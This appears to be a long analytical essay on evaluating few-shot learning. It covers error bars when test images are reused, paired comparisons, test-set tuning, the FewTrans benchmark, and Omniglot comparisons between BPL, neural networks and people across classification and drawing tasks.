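Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, measured how much reusing test images across episodes affects the error bar. They used 5-way 5-shot episodes with 15 queries per class, so each episode needs 100 images. DTD, a texture dataset they tested, has 840 test images. 600 episodes require 60,000 draws from those 840 images, so each image appears about 71 times on average. Running 60,000 episodes would make the error bar ten times narrower without adding any new images. If the 840 images happen to be easier than textures in general, the average score will be too high however many episodes are run, and the error bar won't show it.

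For comparison, the researchers also sampled episodes without reusing any image, stopping when too few images were left for another episode. On DTD, this allows at most eight episodes. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's features, with and without reusing images across episodes.

| Dataset | Test images | Images reused, 600 episodes | No image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
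| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On DTD, the bar becomes almost nine times as wide. On Omniglot it nearly doubles. Quickdraw has so many images that 600 episodes barely touch them, so the usual bar is the wider one there. Averaged over all nine datasets in the study, the bars without reuse are about four times as wide. (One sentence in the paper states a ratio of 3.8 the wrong way round, which contradicts both its abstract and its results.)

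The narrow bar shows how much the score would vary if someone drew new episodes from the same images, and the wide bar shows how much it would vary with new images of the same kind. A reader who wants to know how well a method recognises textures needs the wide bar. Even that may be too narrow, because the same few classes can still recur in different episodes. Omniglot largely avoids this problem in these tests, since an episode uses all 20 drawings of each of its characters.

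The averages in the table also differ. The 4.4-point gap on DTD could easily be chance, given only eight episodes. The six-point gap on traffic signs is too large to be chance, and probably arises because some signs have far more photographs than others. When the program can't reuse images, the rare signs run out early and the later episodes contain only the common ones. If so, the two procedures are somewhat different tests.

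### Comparing two methods on the same episodes

Wide error bars make it hard to say which of two methods is better, but part of the uncertainty comes from differences in episode difficulty that affect both methods. An episode with five similar textures, for example, is hard for almost any method. If researchers test both methods on the same episodes, they can use a paired test, subtracting one score from the other in each episode and putting the error bar on the average difference.

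The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. On traffic signs, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of six points over 131 episodes, the most that Omniglot allows without reuse at 15 queries per class. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives the difference a bar of ±1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.675, the paired bar is ±0.8. A lead of one point would be inconclusive in one analysis and convincing in the other, from the same answers.

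Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between pairs of systems without reusing images. Checking whether the error bars overlapped settled 57 of them, and paired tests settled 94. Some of that gain comes from the overlap rule being stricter than necessary, since two bars can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. Still, pairing requires only keeping the score of every episode, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as a general practice for language models too.

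Using fewer queries can also narrow the error bars, because each episode uses fewer images. For 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, going from 15 queries per class to one raises the number of episodes possible without reusing images from 131 to about 1,300. Each smaller episode gives a much noisier measurement, but in this study the larger number of episodes more than made up for it. With five examples per class, about five queries per class gave the narrowest error bars.

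In one comparison, on traffic signs, the ranking reversed. DINO, a network trained on images without labels, was significantly ahead of CLIP by the usual error bars, but CLIP was significantly ahead by the paired test. The researchers had fine-tuned DINO on the support set, while CLIP picked the nearest class average. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on one dataset but lose on the wider population of images that the dataset was drawn from.

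The ranking must have reversed because the paired test used episodes without repeated images. Pairing alone can't reverse it, since the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. Without repeated images, fine-tuned DINO fell from 84.2% to 74.9% and fine-tuned CLIP from 83.6% to 76.7%. If the later episodes did contain mostly common signs, the reversal may be due more to the mix of classes than to chance. Either way, the narrow error bars around the original scores didn't show how easily the ranking could change.

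### Thirteen mistakes against eighteen

The original Omniglot test has a fixed list of 400 trials, so the uncertainty in a score is that of a count of mistakes out of 400. The 4.5% error rate for people corresponds to 18 mistakes, and the 3.3% rate for BPL corresponds to 13.

For counts like these, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the usual ± formula. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also fails for a perfect score. It would give Polis and Ilin's 100% on the 400 trials a margin of ±0, while the Wilson interval allows for an error rate of up to about 1%.

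The 95% Wilson intervals for the error rates are 2.9% to 7.0% for people and 1.9% to 5.5% for BPL. BPL's error rate is 1.25 percentage points lower, but the interval for that difference runs from about −1.4 to +3.9, so BPL could be almost four points better than people or more than one point worse. The result supports Lake and colleagues' description of the two as comparable, but doesn't show that BPL is better and can't show that they are equal. Researchers would need about 3,700 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points.

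Larger gaps are safer. Prototypical networks made about 55 mistakes, which gives an interval of 10.7% to 17.5%, well clear of both. At the top of the ranking, though, a few answers decide the order. Polis and Ilin's network made ten mistakes without elimination, three fewer than BPL. The most favourable case for the network would be that its ten mistakes were all among BPL's 13, so that the two systems differed on three trials and the network won all three. Two equally good systems that differed on three trials would split them that one-sidedly a quarter of the time. *Local Contrast Learning*, at 98.92%, corresponds to about four mistakes. Its lead over people is roughly three standard errors, and its lead over BPL roughly two. (A standard error is the usual bar before multiplying by 1.96.)

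These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which isn't quite true. The 400 trials form 20 groups of 20, and the trials in each group share the same support images and the same two drawers, so one oddly drawn support character can be wrongly chosen in several trials. The human answers came from 40 people who gave ten each, so one careless participant could account for several of the 18 mistakes.

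*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction to the standard error for grouped questions, which accounts for how much answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one, but on another it was only 10% larger.

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding figure for Omniglot. If answers within a group had a correlation of 0.05, the intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. The lead of *Local Contrast Learning* over BPL would then no longer be convincing, and its lead over people would be only barely so. The correction itself is questionable with only 20 groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals corrected this way were also unreliable on small tests.

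### Tuning on the test

For an error bar to be valid, researchers must also have fixed the system before they looked at the test results. Many systems have adjustable settings, such as the number of layers, the size of each adjustment to the weights, or the length of training. If researchers try several versions and report the one with the best test score, they select partly for luck.

Lake and colleagues chose their simple convolutional network from seven designs by its one-shot score, which probably made it look slightly better than it was. Its error rate on the original Omniglot test was 13.5%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If all seven designs had been equally good and their luck independent, the best would have looked about 2.3 points better than it was, on average. The true effect is probably smaller, because the designs were tested on the same trials and so shared much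 of their luck. Choosing the network this way favoured the baseline, so it can't explain BPL's ten-point lead.

Selection can be harder to spot in recent work with CLIP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* that the original version of Tip-Adapter, which compares queries with stored features of the support images, chose two of its settings by searching on the test set. They also note that the common protocol for few-shot CLIP tests supplies extra labelled images for choosing settings. A "one-shot" system may therefore have used many more labels than its name suggests.

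One study measured how much tuning on the test set raises scores. It tested methods that represent each class by a mixture of its name and the average of its support images, with a blending ratio that sets how much each counts. It compared the ratio that did best on the test set with one estimated from the support images alone, by leaving out each image in turn and trying to classify it. Across ten datasets and five pretrained models, the estimated ratio scored within 0.9 points of the test-tuned one.

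So tuning on the test set gained little here, and the tuned mixture still lost to two linear classifiers that used no extra labels. CLAP beat it by 1.9 points on average and LP++ by 1.5. Li and colleagues computed these differences in pairs, and the 95% intervals (0.9 to 3.0 for CLAP and 0.3 to 2.6 for LP++) exclude zero.

ImageNet is a particular problem because researchers normally use its official validation images as the test set. *LAMP* (2026), which adapts CLIP without further training, uses those 50,000 images both to choose its settings and to compute its score, as earlier published code did. The paper discloses this and describes its confidence intervals as conditional on the selected models, so they don't account for any luck in the selection.

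Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) used an easy alternative in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*. They chose one group of settings by its average accuracy on the validation images of ten datasets, none of them ImageNet, then used it for every dataset and every number of shots. Their method has only two settings to choose, so there was little room for a lucky choice. As a check, they also chose the settings for each dataset without using that dataset, and the average score fell by at most half a point.

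At the other extreme, *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) chooses settings for each dataset by the accuracy on the queries of a single random episode, then averages the results over five episodes. Using the queries' labels in this way is tuning on test data, though only a little of it. The small number of episodes is probably the bigger problem. If episodes vary by 6.3 points, as in the example at the start, the 95% bar for five of them is ±7.9 points. (The multiplier 1.96 is too small for so few episodes, and the correct value is 2.78.)

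### FewTrans: a benchmark built around these problems

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced FewTrans, a benchmark for adapting pretrained models to new tasks with few examples. The paper first reported one-shot tests of DINOv2-small, a later relative of DINO, on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs of different types of land. The 95% range for a single test's score ran from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which example the model received for each class. Earlier papers often averaged only one to three such samples and gave no error bars. With so few samples, a different random draw could change which model scores highest.

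The best settings also varied between tasks. Across ten one-shot EuroSAT tasks with the same classes, the best number of passes through the training examples ranged from 15 to 40, and the best step size for the pretrained layers varied by a factor of 25. On one task, accuracy ranged from around 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings. A researcher who tunes these settings on labelled test images could therefore gain far more than by tuning only the single blending ratio that Li and colleagues studied.

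The standard way to check a method's settings is cross-validation, which trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. With one example per class, there is nothing to split. With five, holding one back changes the task, because the best settings for four examples may not be the best for five. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro et al., 2024) found that current validation techniques do not reliably estimate how well a method does on an individual task, although they can still help in choosing between methods.

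For each task, FewTrans adapts the model separately with every combination in a grid of settings, then averages the scores that the resulting classifiers give to each class, so it doesn't have to choose a single combination. It centres the grid on settings that worked well on a separate dataset. The table shows one-shot accuracy over 50 tasks, with nine combinations of step sizes.

| Dataset | Worst single setting | Average of the nine | Best single setting | Combined classifier |
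|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

On EuroSAT, the combined classifier did almost as well as the best setting, without anyone needing to know which setting that was. On Aircraft, it beat all nine settings. Combining classifiers makes the comparison fair, but the score is for the group, and a user who trains just one may get a lower score. Methods that are sensitive to their settings tend to lose more from the averaging, though the correlation is modest (0.38). Luo and colleagues consider this larger loss an advantage of the approach, since sensitive methods are also risky to use without labels for tuning.

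The full benchmark has ten datasets, including images of textures, flowers, fungi, plant diseases and sketches. The researchers left out three popular datasets that had become too easy and one with many wrong labels. Most tasks have between two and 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class and more images for some classes than others. Each method is tested on the same 600 tasks per dataset.

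The table gives average accuracy for different ways of adapting CLIP. The methods in the upper part use only CLIP's image network, while those in the lower part can also use the class names.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Image network only** | |
| New final layer, all else frozen | 77.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning of all weights | 81.0% |
| LoRA (small added sets of weights) | 81.2% |
| TSA, the best specialised method | 82.3% |
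| **Images and class names** | |
| No examples, class names only | 69.1% |
| CoOp | 80.1% |
| CoCoOp, the best method that learns prompts | 81.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning of both networks | 82.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning of the text network | 83.8% |

The elaborate methods score at most 1.3 points above plain fine-tuning in the upper part and below it in the lower part. Luo and colleagues also tested the adapted models on classes for which they had received no examples. On these classes, the original CLIP scored 69.3% using only class names. Every method that learns prompts scored lower than that, while plain fine-tuning scored up to 71.3%. The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the method. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 68.9% with ResNet-50, an older network, to 85.3% with DINOv2-base.

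Luo and colleagues call the methods in the upper part very similar because their error bars overlap, but the error bars on these averages are too wide. The ±1.0 printed beside plain fine-tuning's 81.0% matches the average of its error bars on the ten datasets. An average over ten datasets varies less than the result on any one of them, so the correct error bar is about ±0.3. TSA's 1.3-point lead is therefore probably real on these datasets, though small.

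The researchers ran a paired test between plain fine-tuning and LoRA, in which LoRA was ahead by 0.85 points overall. They report a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁷ (the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good) and an effect size of 0.22 (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across tasks). The difference wasn't statistically significant on six of the ten datasets.

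The p-value and the effect size of 0.22 don't fit the stated total of 6,000 tasks, which would make the p-value far smaller. They fit about 500 tasks, or 50 per dataset. With either total, an effect of 0.22 means that plain fine-tuning would still score higher on about two tasks in five, if the differences roughly follow a bell curve.

Bensaid and colleagues also found little advantage in elaborate methods. Their simple linear classifier scored 87.1% with one example per class, 11 points above the best published result. But the classifier used a newer pretrained model, which scored 83.8% from class names alone. When they ran earlier methods on the same model's features, none did materially better than the simple classifier.

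### What a report should state

Miller recommends printing the number of questions, the number of groups they fall into and the standard error beside every score, and giving paired differences when comparing models. For a few-shot benchmark, a reader needs somewhat more:

- the number of episodes and of queries per class, along with the number of different test images and classes behind them
- whether episodes reuse images, and what the "±" stands for, since some papers print a standard deviation or a standard error instead of a 95% interval
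- for a fixed list of trials, the number of mistakes as well as the percentage
- for a claim that one method beats another, the average difference on the same episodes, with its own error bar
- how many designs and settings the researchers tried, which images they used to choose among them, and how many labels that took beyond the support set
- the spread between individual episodes, for anyone who will have only one support set

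If papers published the score of every episode and the random seed used to generate the episodes, other researchers could calculate most of the statistics the papers leave out. For the original Omniglot test, a file of 400 right-or-wrong answers per system would allow every paired comparison between systems.

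## Comparing machines with people

On the original Omniglot test, people got 4.5% of trials wrong and BPL got 3.3% wrong. The title of the 2015 paper describes the result as "human-level concept learning". How well that phrase fits depends on how the researchers tested the people and on the study's four other tasks, in which people and BPL drew characters instead of choosing among them.

### The people behind the 4.5%

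Lake and colleagues recruited 40 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. They then did ten trials, one picked at random from each of the ten alphabets, and learned after every trial whether they were right. The researchers aimed to pay about six dollars an hour, with nothing extra for accuracy.

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues called the 4.5% an upper bound on the human error rate because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. People who took their time might make fewer mistakes, but we can't tell from this study how many fewer. A system that reaches 4.5% has therefore only matched people who were answering quickly. BPL's small lead could be due to chance, and it might disappear against more careful participants.

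The design also makes it hard to check whether people and machines fail on the same characters. Forty people each did ten of the test's 400 trials, picked at random for each person, so each trial got one human answer on average. If the picks were independent, more than a third of the trials had no human answer, and most of the rest had only one or two.

BPL is "human-level" in the sense that it and a group of American adults chose the right character about equally often. That doesn't show they learn equally well from the same experience, because the participants had decades of reading and writing behind them and BPL had only its background set. The participants also got feedback during the test, while BPL did not.

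Retraining BPL on five alphabets was one way to bring the model's experience closer to people's. *The Omniglot Jr. challenge* (Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues, 2021) instead collected Omniglot letters drawn by children aged three to six, who have much less experience than adults. When trained on the children's data, BPL classified more accurately than the children and drew more adult-looking letters. That is a mismatch for anyone who wants to model how children learn. Kosoy and colleagues proposed reproducing the children's distinctive mistakes as the goal.

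### The four drawing tasks

Classification has a right answer, but there are many good ways to draw a new letter, so Lake and colleagues used what they called visual Turing tests for the other tasks. The name refers to Alan Turing's idea of testing whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. A judge sees human and machine drawings side by side and says which are the machine's. Ideally for the machine, judges are right 50% of the time, the same as if they were guessing.

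To test how well BPL could parse a character into strokes, the researchers showed judges two films of the same character being drawn, one by a person and one by BPL. The ink changed colour whenever the pen lifted, so judges could see each stroke's start, end, order and direction. All the films lasted about five seconds because BPL doesn't predict a person's exact timing.

In the task of drawing new examples, 18 people each saw a single drawing of each of 25 unfamiliar characters and drew a new example of each. This gave nine human drawings for each of 50 characters. BPL made nine drawings of each character from the same images, and judges compared the two grids of nine.

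In a freer task, 36 people saw ten characters from a foreign alphabet and drew a new one that might belong to it. They did this for ten alphabets. In the last task, 21 people looked at 40 Omniglot characters for inspiration, then invented ten characters each with no alphabet as a guide.

To remove clues that had nothing to do with the characters, the researchers redrew all the strokes, human and machine, with the same digital ink, and they matched the sizes in the task of drawing new examples. In both invention tasks, people had only three seconds once they started to draw. This kept them from making complicated characters that would have been obviously human, but it also means that BPL was compared with people's quick, simple inventions.

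| Task | Judges' accuracy | Judges reliably better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing a character into strokes (films) | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| Drawing a new example | 52% | 3 of 48 |
| Inventing a character for an alphabet | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| Inventing a character freely | 51% | 2 of 25 |

BPL did worst at parsing, where the judges as a group were clearly better than chance. They were only just better than chance on new examples (p = 0.048), and their averages on the two invention tasks were indistinguishable from guessing.

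The 49% is less impressive than it looks, because ten judges were reliably wrong, in addition to the eight who were reliably right. More than half of the 35 could therefore tell the two sets of drawings apart, but many were mistaken about which set was human. An average near 50% can occur when judges see no difference or when they see one but disagree about which set is human, so individual results are needed to distinguish the two cases.

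A control experiment raises another doubt about this task. Lake and colleagues showed the characters BPL had invented with the wrong alphabets, and judges still scored 49%. The judges evidently weren't checking whether a character suited its alphabet, which was the point of the task. Among the nine judges who mentioned style when asked about their strategy, four expected the computer to stray further from the examples and five expected people to. In a separate experiment that Lake and colleagues cite, BPL captured an alphabet's style about as strongly as people did, but the 49% isn't evidence of this.

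When the program redrew characters from the alphabet instead of inventing new ones, the judges caught it 68% of the time.

A result near 50% is also less convincing when it comes from fewer judges. Zou and Kurtz's program, which learns from a single drawing, had results of 52.0% for inventing characters in the style of an alphabet and 47.5% for inventing them freely. They report a standard deviation of 14.7 points among the judges' individual scores in the first test. With twenty judges, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so the program could be as easy to detect as BPL was at parsing.

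Control trials can help with this. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), which compares where people and a vision system look in an image, used 36 ordinary trials, 36 that paired human behaviour with other human behaviour, and 36 that paired human behaviour with random behaviour. The human-only trials show how judges respond when there is no machine to detect, and the random ones show whether they can spot an obvious fake. The 2015 study had no human-only trials, but it included deliberately damaged versions of BPL.

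### Removing parts of BPL

Lake and colleagues used the damaged versions of BPL in the drawing tasks as well as in classification. One version lacked what BPL had learned about which strokes are likely and how they connect, another overestimated how much drawings of the same character vary, and the last drew each character as one continuous line.

The table shows the error rate in classification and, for the drawing tasks, how often judges identified the machine. Lower is better for classification, and closer to 50% is better for the rest.

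| Version of BPL | Classification error | Parsing | New example | Invention for an alphabet | Free invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.3% | 59% | 52% | 49% | 51% or 57%* |
| No learned stroke preferences | 3.5% | 63% | 54% | 69% | 64% |
| Too much variation | 11.0% | – | 80% | – | – |
| One continuous line | 14.0% | – | 65% | – | 68% |

\* BPL scored 51% with an extension that reuses strokes from characters it has already seen, and 57% without it. The damaged versions lacked the extension, so 57% is the fairer score to compare them with.

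BPL classified characters almost as well without its learned stroke preferences, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to test whether a system understands characters as combinations of familiar parts. A system can evidently classify very well without knowing which parts are common or how they usually fit together. Lake and colleagues similarly concluded that a more general notion of parts, found in the image itself, may be enough for classification but not for some of the more creative tasks.

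This is probably because the image supplies most of the necessary information. Many different sets of strokes could produce a plus sign, but the natural ones often fit the pixels best, so even a model that doesn't favor natural strokes tends to find them. This would also explain why the damaged version drew new examples almost as convincingly as the full one, although with only 21 judges for the damaged version, the test could have missed a modest difference. When BPL has to invent a character, it has no image to work from, and judges identified the damaged version's characters as machine-made 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the full version.

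Of the five tasks, inventing a character for an alphabet most clearly depends on what BPL learned about strokes. Machine-learning researchers have done little work on this task.

The 14.0% error rate for the one-line version shows that a single line is a bad way to represent a character, but it doesn't establish that classification requires parts. This version had to draw straight through every gap where a person would lift the pen, so some of its errors may come from those extra lines. Also, Polis and Ilin's network, which has no built-in model of strokes, later made fewer errors than the full BPL.

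Stroke order mattered more in the films. Judges' accuracy rose from 59% to 71% when the researchers gave BPL's strokes a random order and direction, and to 67% when they played the drawings backwards. But for the version without learned stroke preferences, accuracy was 63% with or without a random order. Judges seem to notice an odd stroke order mainly when the strokes themselves look right.

### Neural networks that draw characters

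By 2019, several neural networks could draw Omniglot characters, but Lake and colleagues doubted that the networks' new examples would pass a visual Turing test. Some networks varied a character so much that it became a different one, and others hardly varied it at all. Few of the systems attempted more than one or two of the tasks. Of the nine systems besides BPL in a table by Feinman and Lake, five attempted only classification, and none attempted more than three tasks.

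Feinman and Lake's model attempts four of the Omniglot tasks. Like BPL, it builds a character stroke by stroke, but it uses neural networks to choose each step. One network uses the drawing so far to select where the next stroke starts, another selects its path, and a third determines whether the character is finished. BPL chooses its strokes largely independently of one another, which is why the characters it generates without extra help look simpler than real ones.

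In an earlier paper, *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), Feinman and Lake compared three designs for inventing characters. The design that built characters most explicitly from parts generalised best.

The four-task model has a measured classification score, but its drawings have only been inspected by eye. Its division of characters into strokes looks more consistent than BPL's where people agree on how to divide them, and more varied where people disagree. Some of its new examples have strokes that don't join cleanly. Feinman and Lake left visual Turing tests and the task of inventing characters for a given alphabet to later work.

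They also compared how probable each model considers unseen drawings, averaged per pixel, and theirs came out ahead of two neural networks. But the three models worked with images of different sizes, and the ranking simply follows the size. Most pixels in a large drawing are easy to guess from their neighbours, so this comparison says little. (The paper's table also swaps the per-pixel figures of the other two models, which is easy to check by dividing their totals by the number of pixels.)

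BPL has an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 5.7% for Feinman and Lake's model. Feinman and Lake suggest that BPL does better because it has explicit rules for how strokes connect. But the damaged version of BPL, which had no such rules, still had an error rate of only 3.5%, so the explanation is probably something else.

### Measuring diversity and recognisability

Visual Turing tests need new judges for every model, and their single score doesn't show what is wrong with the drawings. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) proposed two automatic measures instead. A model takes one drawing of a character and produces many new ones.

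- *Diversity* is how much the new drawings differ from one another. The measure is the standard deviation of their embeddings.
- *Recognisability* is how often a one-shot classifier, usually a prototypical network, assigns the new drawings to the right character out of 20.

A program that copies the example every time would have perfect recognisability, provided the classifier recognises the example, but no diversity. A program that scribbles at random would produce diverse drawings, but they would be hard to recognise. Good drawings need both qualities, and the researchers compared each model's scores on the two measures with those of human drawings.

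Two common families of drawing networks failed in opposite ways. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce drawings that a second network can't tell from real ones, made recognisable drawings that were too similar. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and reconstruct them, made varied drawings that were harder to recognise. Changes in training could move a model between the two extremes. For one autoencoder, raising the number of drawings of each character presented together in training from two to 20 increased recognisability from 53% to 96% and halved diversity. The best version of this model came close to people's scores for recognisability and diversity.

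Boutin and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the human reference point, which comes from the Omniglot drawings. Those drawings are careful copies, so a model that matches the reference point has matched only the diversity of careful copies. The 2015 drawing task is better in this respect because participants were asked to draw a new example.

Later work by the same group criticises visual Turing tests for not measuring diversity. The tests' scores do not measure it, but Lake and colleagues' judges saw nine drawings at a time and could notice when all nine looked alike. The judges detected a version of BPL with too little variation relatively easily.

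*Diffusion Models as Artists* applied the two measures to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a drawing appears. On average, their drawings were closer to human ones than those of the earlier networks. The researchers then used a larger collection, QuickDraw-FS, which has 500 sketches of each of 665 visual concepts. They sorted the sketches by originality, meaning the distance from the example, and measured recognisability at each level rather than only on average.

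People's most original sketches were recognisable more often than the models'. At an originality of 0.75, 96% of human sketches were recognisable, compared with about 92% for the best diffusion model and 87% for a more basic one. The models' sketches could match people's in originality or in recognisability, but less easily in both at once.

In a follow-up, *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues concluded that the gap in one-shot drawing was "almost closed". They trained diffusion models on compressed versions of the sketches and tried several ways of organising the compressed space. The best single method kept each sketch close to the example of its class, as prototypical networks do. It brought the model within 0.04 of the human point, compared with 0.15 for a method based on ordinary classification.

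One reason for caution about "almost closed" is that the recognisability score comes from a prototypical network, so it may favour models trained on the same principle. The researchers argue that the comparison is fair because the same network scores people and machines, but it could still favour one kind of machine over another. They do have separate evidence from maps of which parts of a sketch matter for recognising it, where the prototype-based model agreed best with people.

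The other problem is that the people and the models did different tasks. The QuickDraw sketches come from an online game in which players had 20 seconds to draw an object from its name. Someone asked to draw a cat has seen thousands of cats and needs no example, whereas the diffusion models had to draw a new concept from one sketch of it. The human sketches are a useful target for varied, recognisable drawings, but they don't show how well people draw something they have seen only once. Tiedemann and colleagues' experiment with invented shapes is a better test of that.

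### Drawing by current systems

Recent studies of machine drawing mostly concern creativity rather than learning a class from an example. *PainterBench* (2026) gives language models drawing tools and asks them to complete an unfinished shape or transform an object. It reports that the average drawing by 14 models was more creative than 83% of human drawings, but more recognisable than only 36%. Ten of the models scored below the human average for recognisability. This resembles the earlier problem of drawings that are original but hard to recognise, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

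Not all studies have found machines ahead of people on creativity. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) found that an image generator still trailed people. Results like these depend on the instructions. *Pencils to Pixels* (2025) compares 1,338 drawings by children, adults and AI. The children had a thick pencil and five minutes per drawing, while the basic prompt for the AI specified the colour, pen type, line thickness and art style.

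Some current systems draw by writing programs, broadly as BPL does. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) finds that general-purpose coding agents are good at getting a picture's structure right and following instructions about how its parts fit together, but weaker on visual richness. Omniglot might suit these agents well, because its characters have structure but no visual richness. However, most of the study's scores come from automated judges, and the researchers assessed learning from examples only by eye.

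Parsing has become a specialised problem. *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery via Autoregressive Ordered Stroke Instance Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts a character's strokes in order from an image, then the pen's movement within each stroke. It notes that the problem is inherently ambiguous, especially where strokes cross or touch, because the ink alone may not show which stroke a mark belongs to.

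None of these studies runs the five Omniglot tasks, so they can't show whether a current system would match BPL on them.

### One model or separate tests

Lake and colleagues argue that the real Omniglot challenge is to do all five tasks with a single model. A person who has learned a new letter can recognise it, write it and break it into parts, and seems to use the same knowledge for all three. A network trained only to classify can't do the others, so they think it isn't a plausible account of human concepts on its own. They complain that researchers usually add datasets rather than tasks. Matching networks, for example, were tested on three datasets but only one task.

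Requiring one model to perform several tasks is reasonable if the goal is to explain human concepts. It matters much less to a library that wants to sort characters and has no need to invent new ones. Separate tests are also easier to interpret. The experiments with damaged versions of BPL were informative because they reported each task separately, and a combined score would have hidden the difference between 3.5% and 69%.

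It is also unclear what counts as a single model. BPL needed an extra component to invent characters for an alphabet, and it needed a version of that component to reach 51% on free invention. Feinman and Lake describe BPL's procedure for free invention as complicated. A large language model with drawing tools is a single model in the obvious sense and could attempt all five tasks, but it might use unrelated methods for them.

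Even taken together, the five tasks leave out much of how people understand and use concepts. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that BPL lacks explicit knowledge of symmetry, parallel lines and optional features such as the crossbar on a 7. People also use concepts to plan, explain and communicate, which none of the tasks covers. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of models of concept learning, notes that concentrating on one class of concepts makes a model easier to build, while people learn flexibly across many domains.

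The claim about human concepts depends on whether the tasks draw on shared knowledge, and researchers could test that more directly than by counting tasks. If the knowledge is shared, a model that divides a character into strokes incorrectly, for example by treating two touching strokes as one, should repeat the error when it draws new examples, and the error should also affect which characters it confuses. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for people or for BPL. It would require running several tasks on the same characters and keeping the results for each character. This test is a stronger reason for running the tasks together than the wish to find one winning model.
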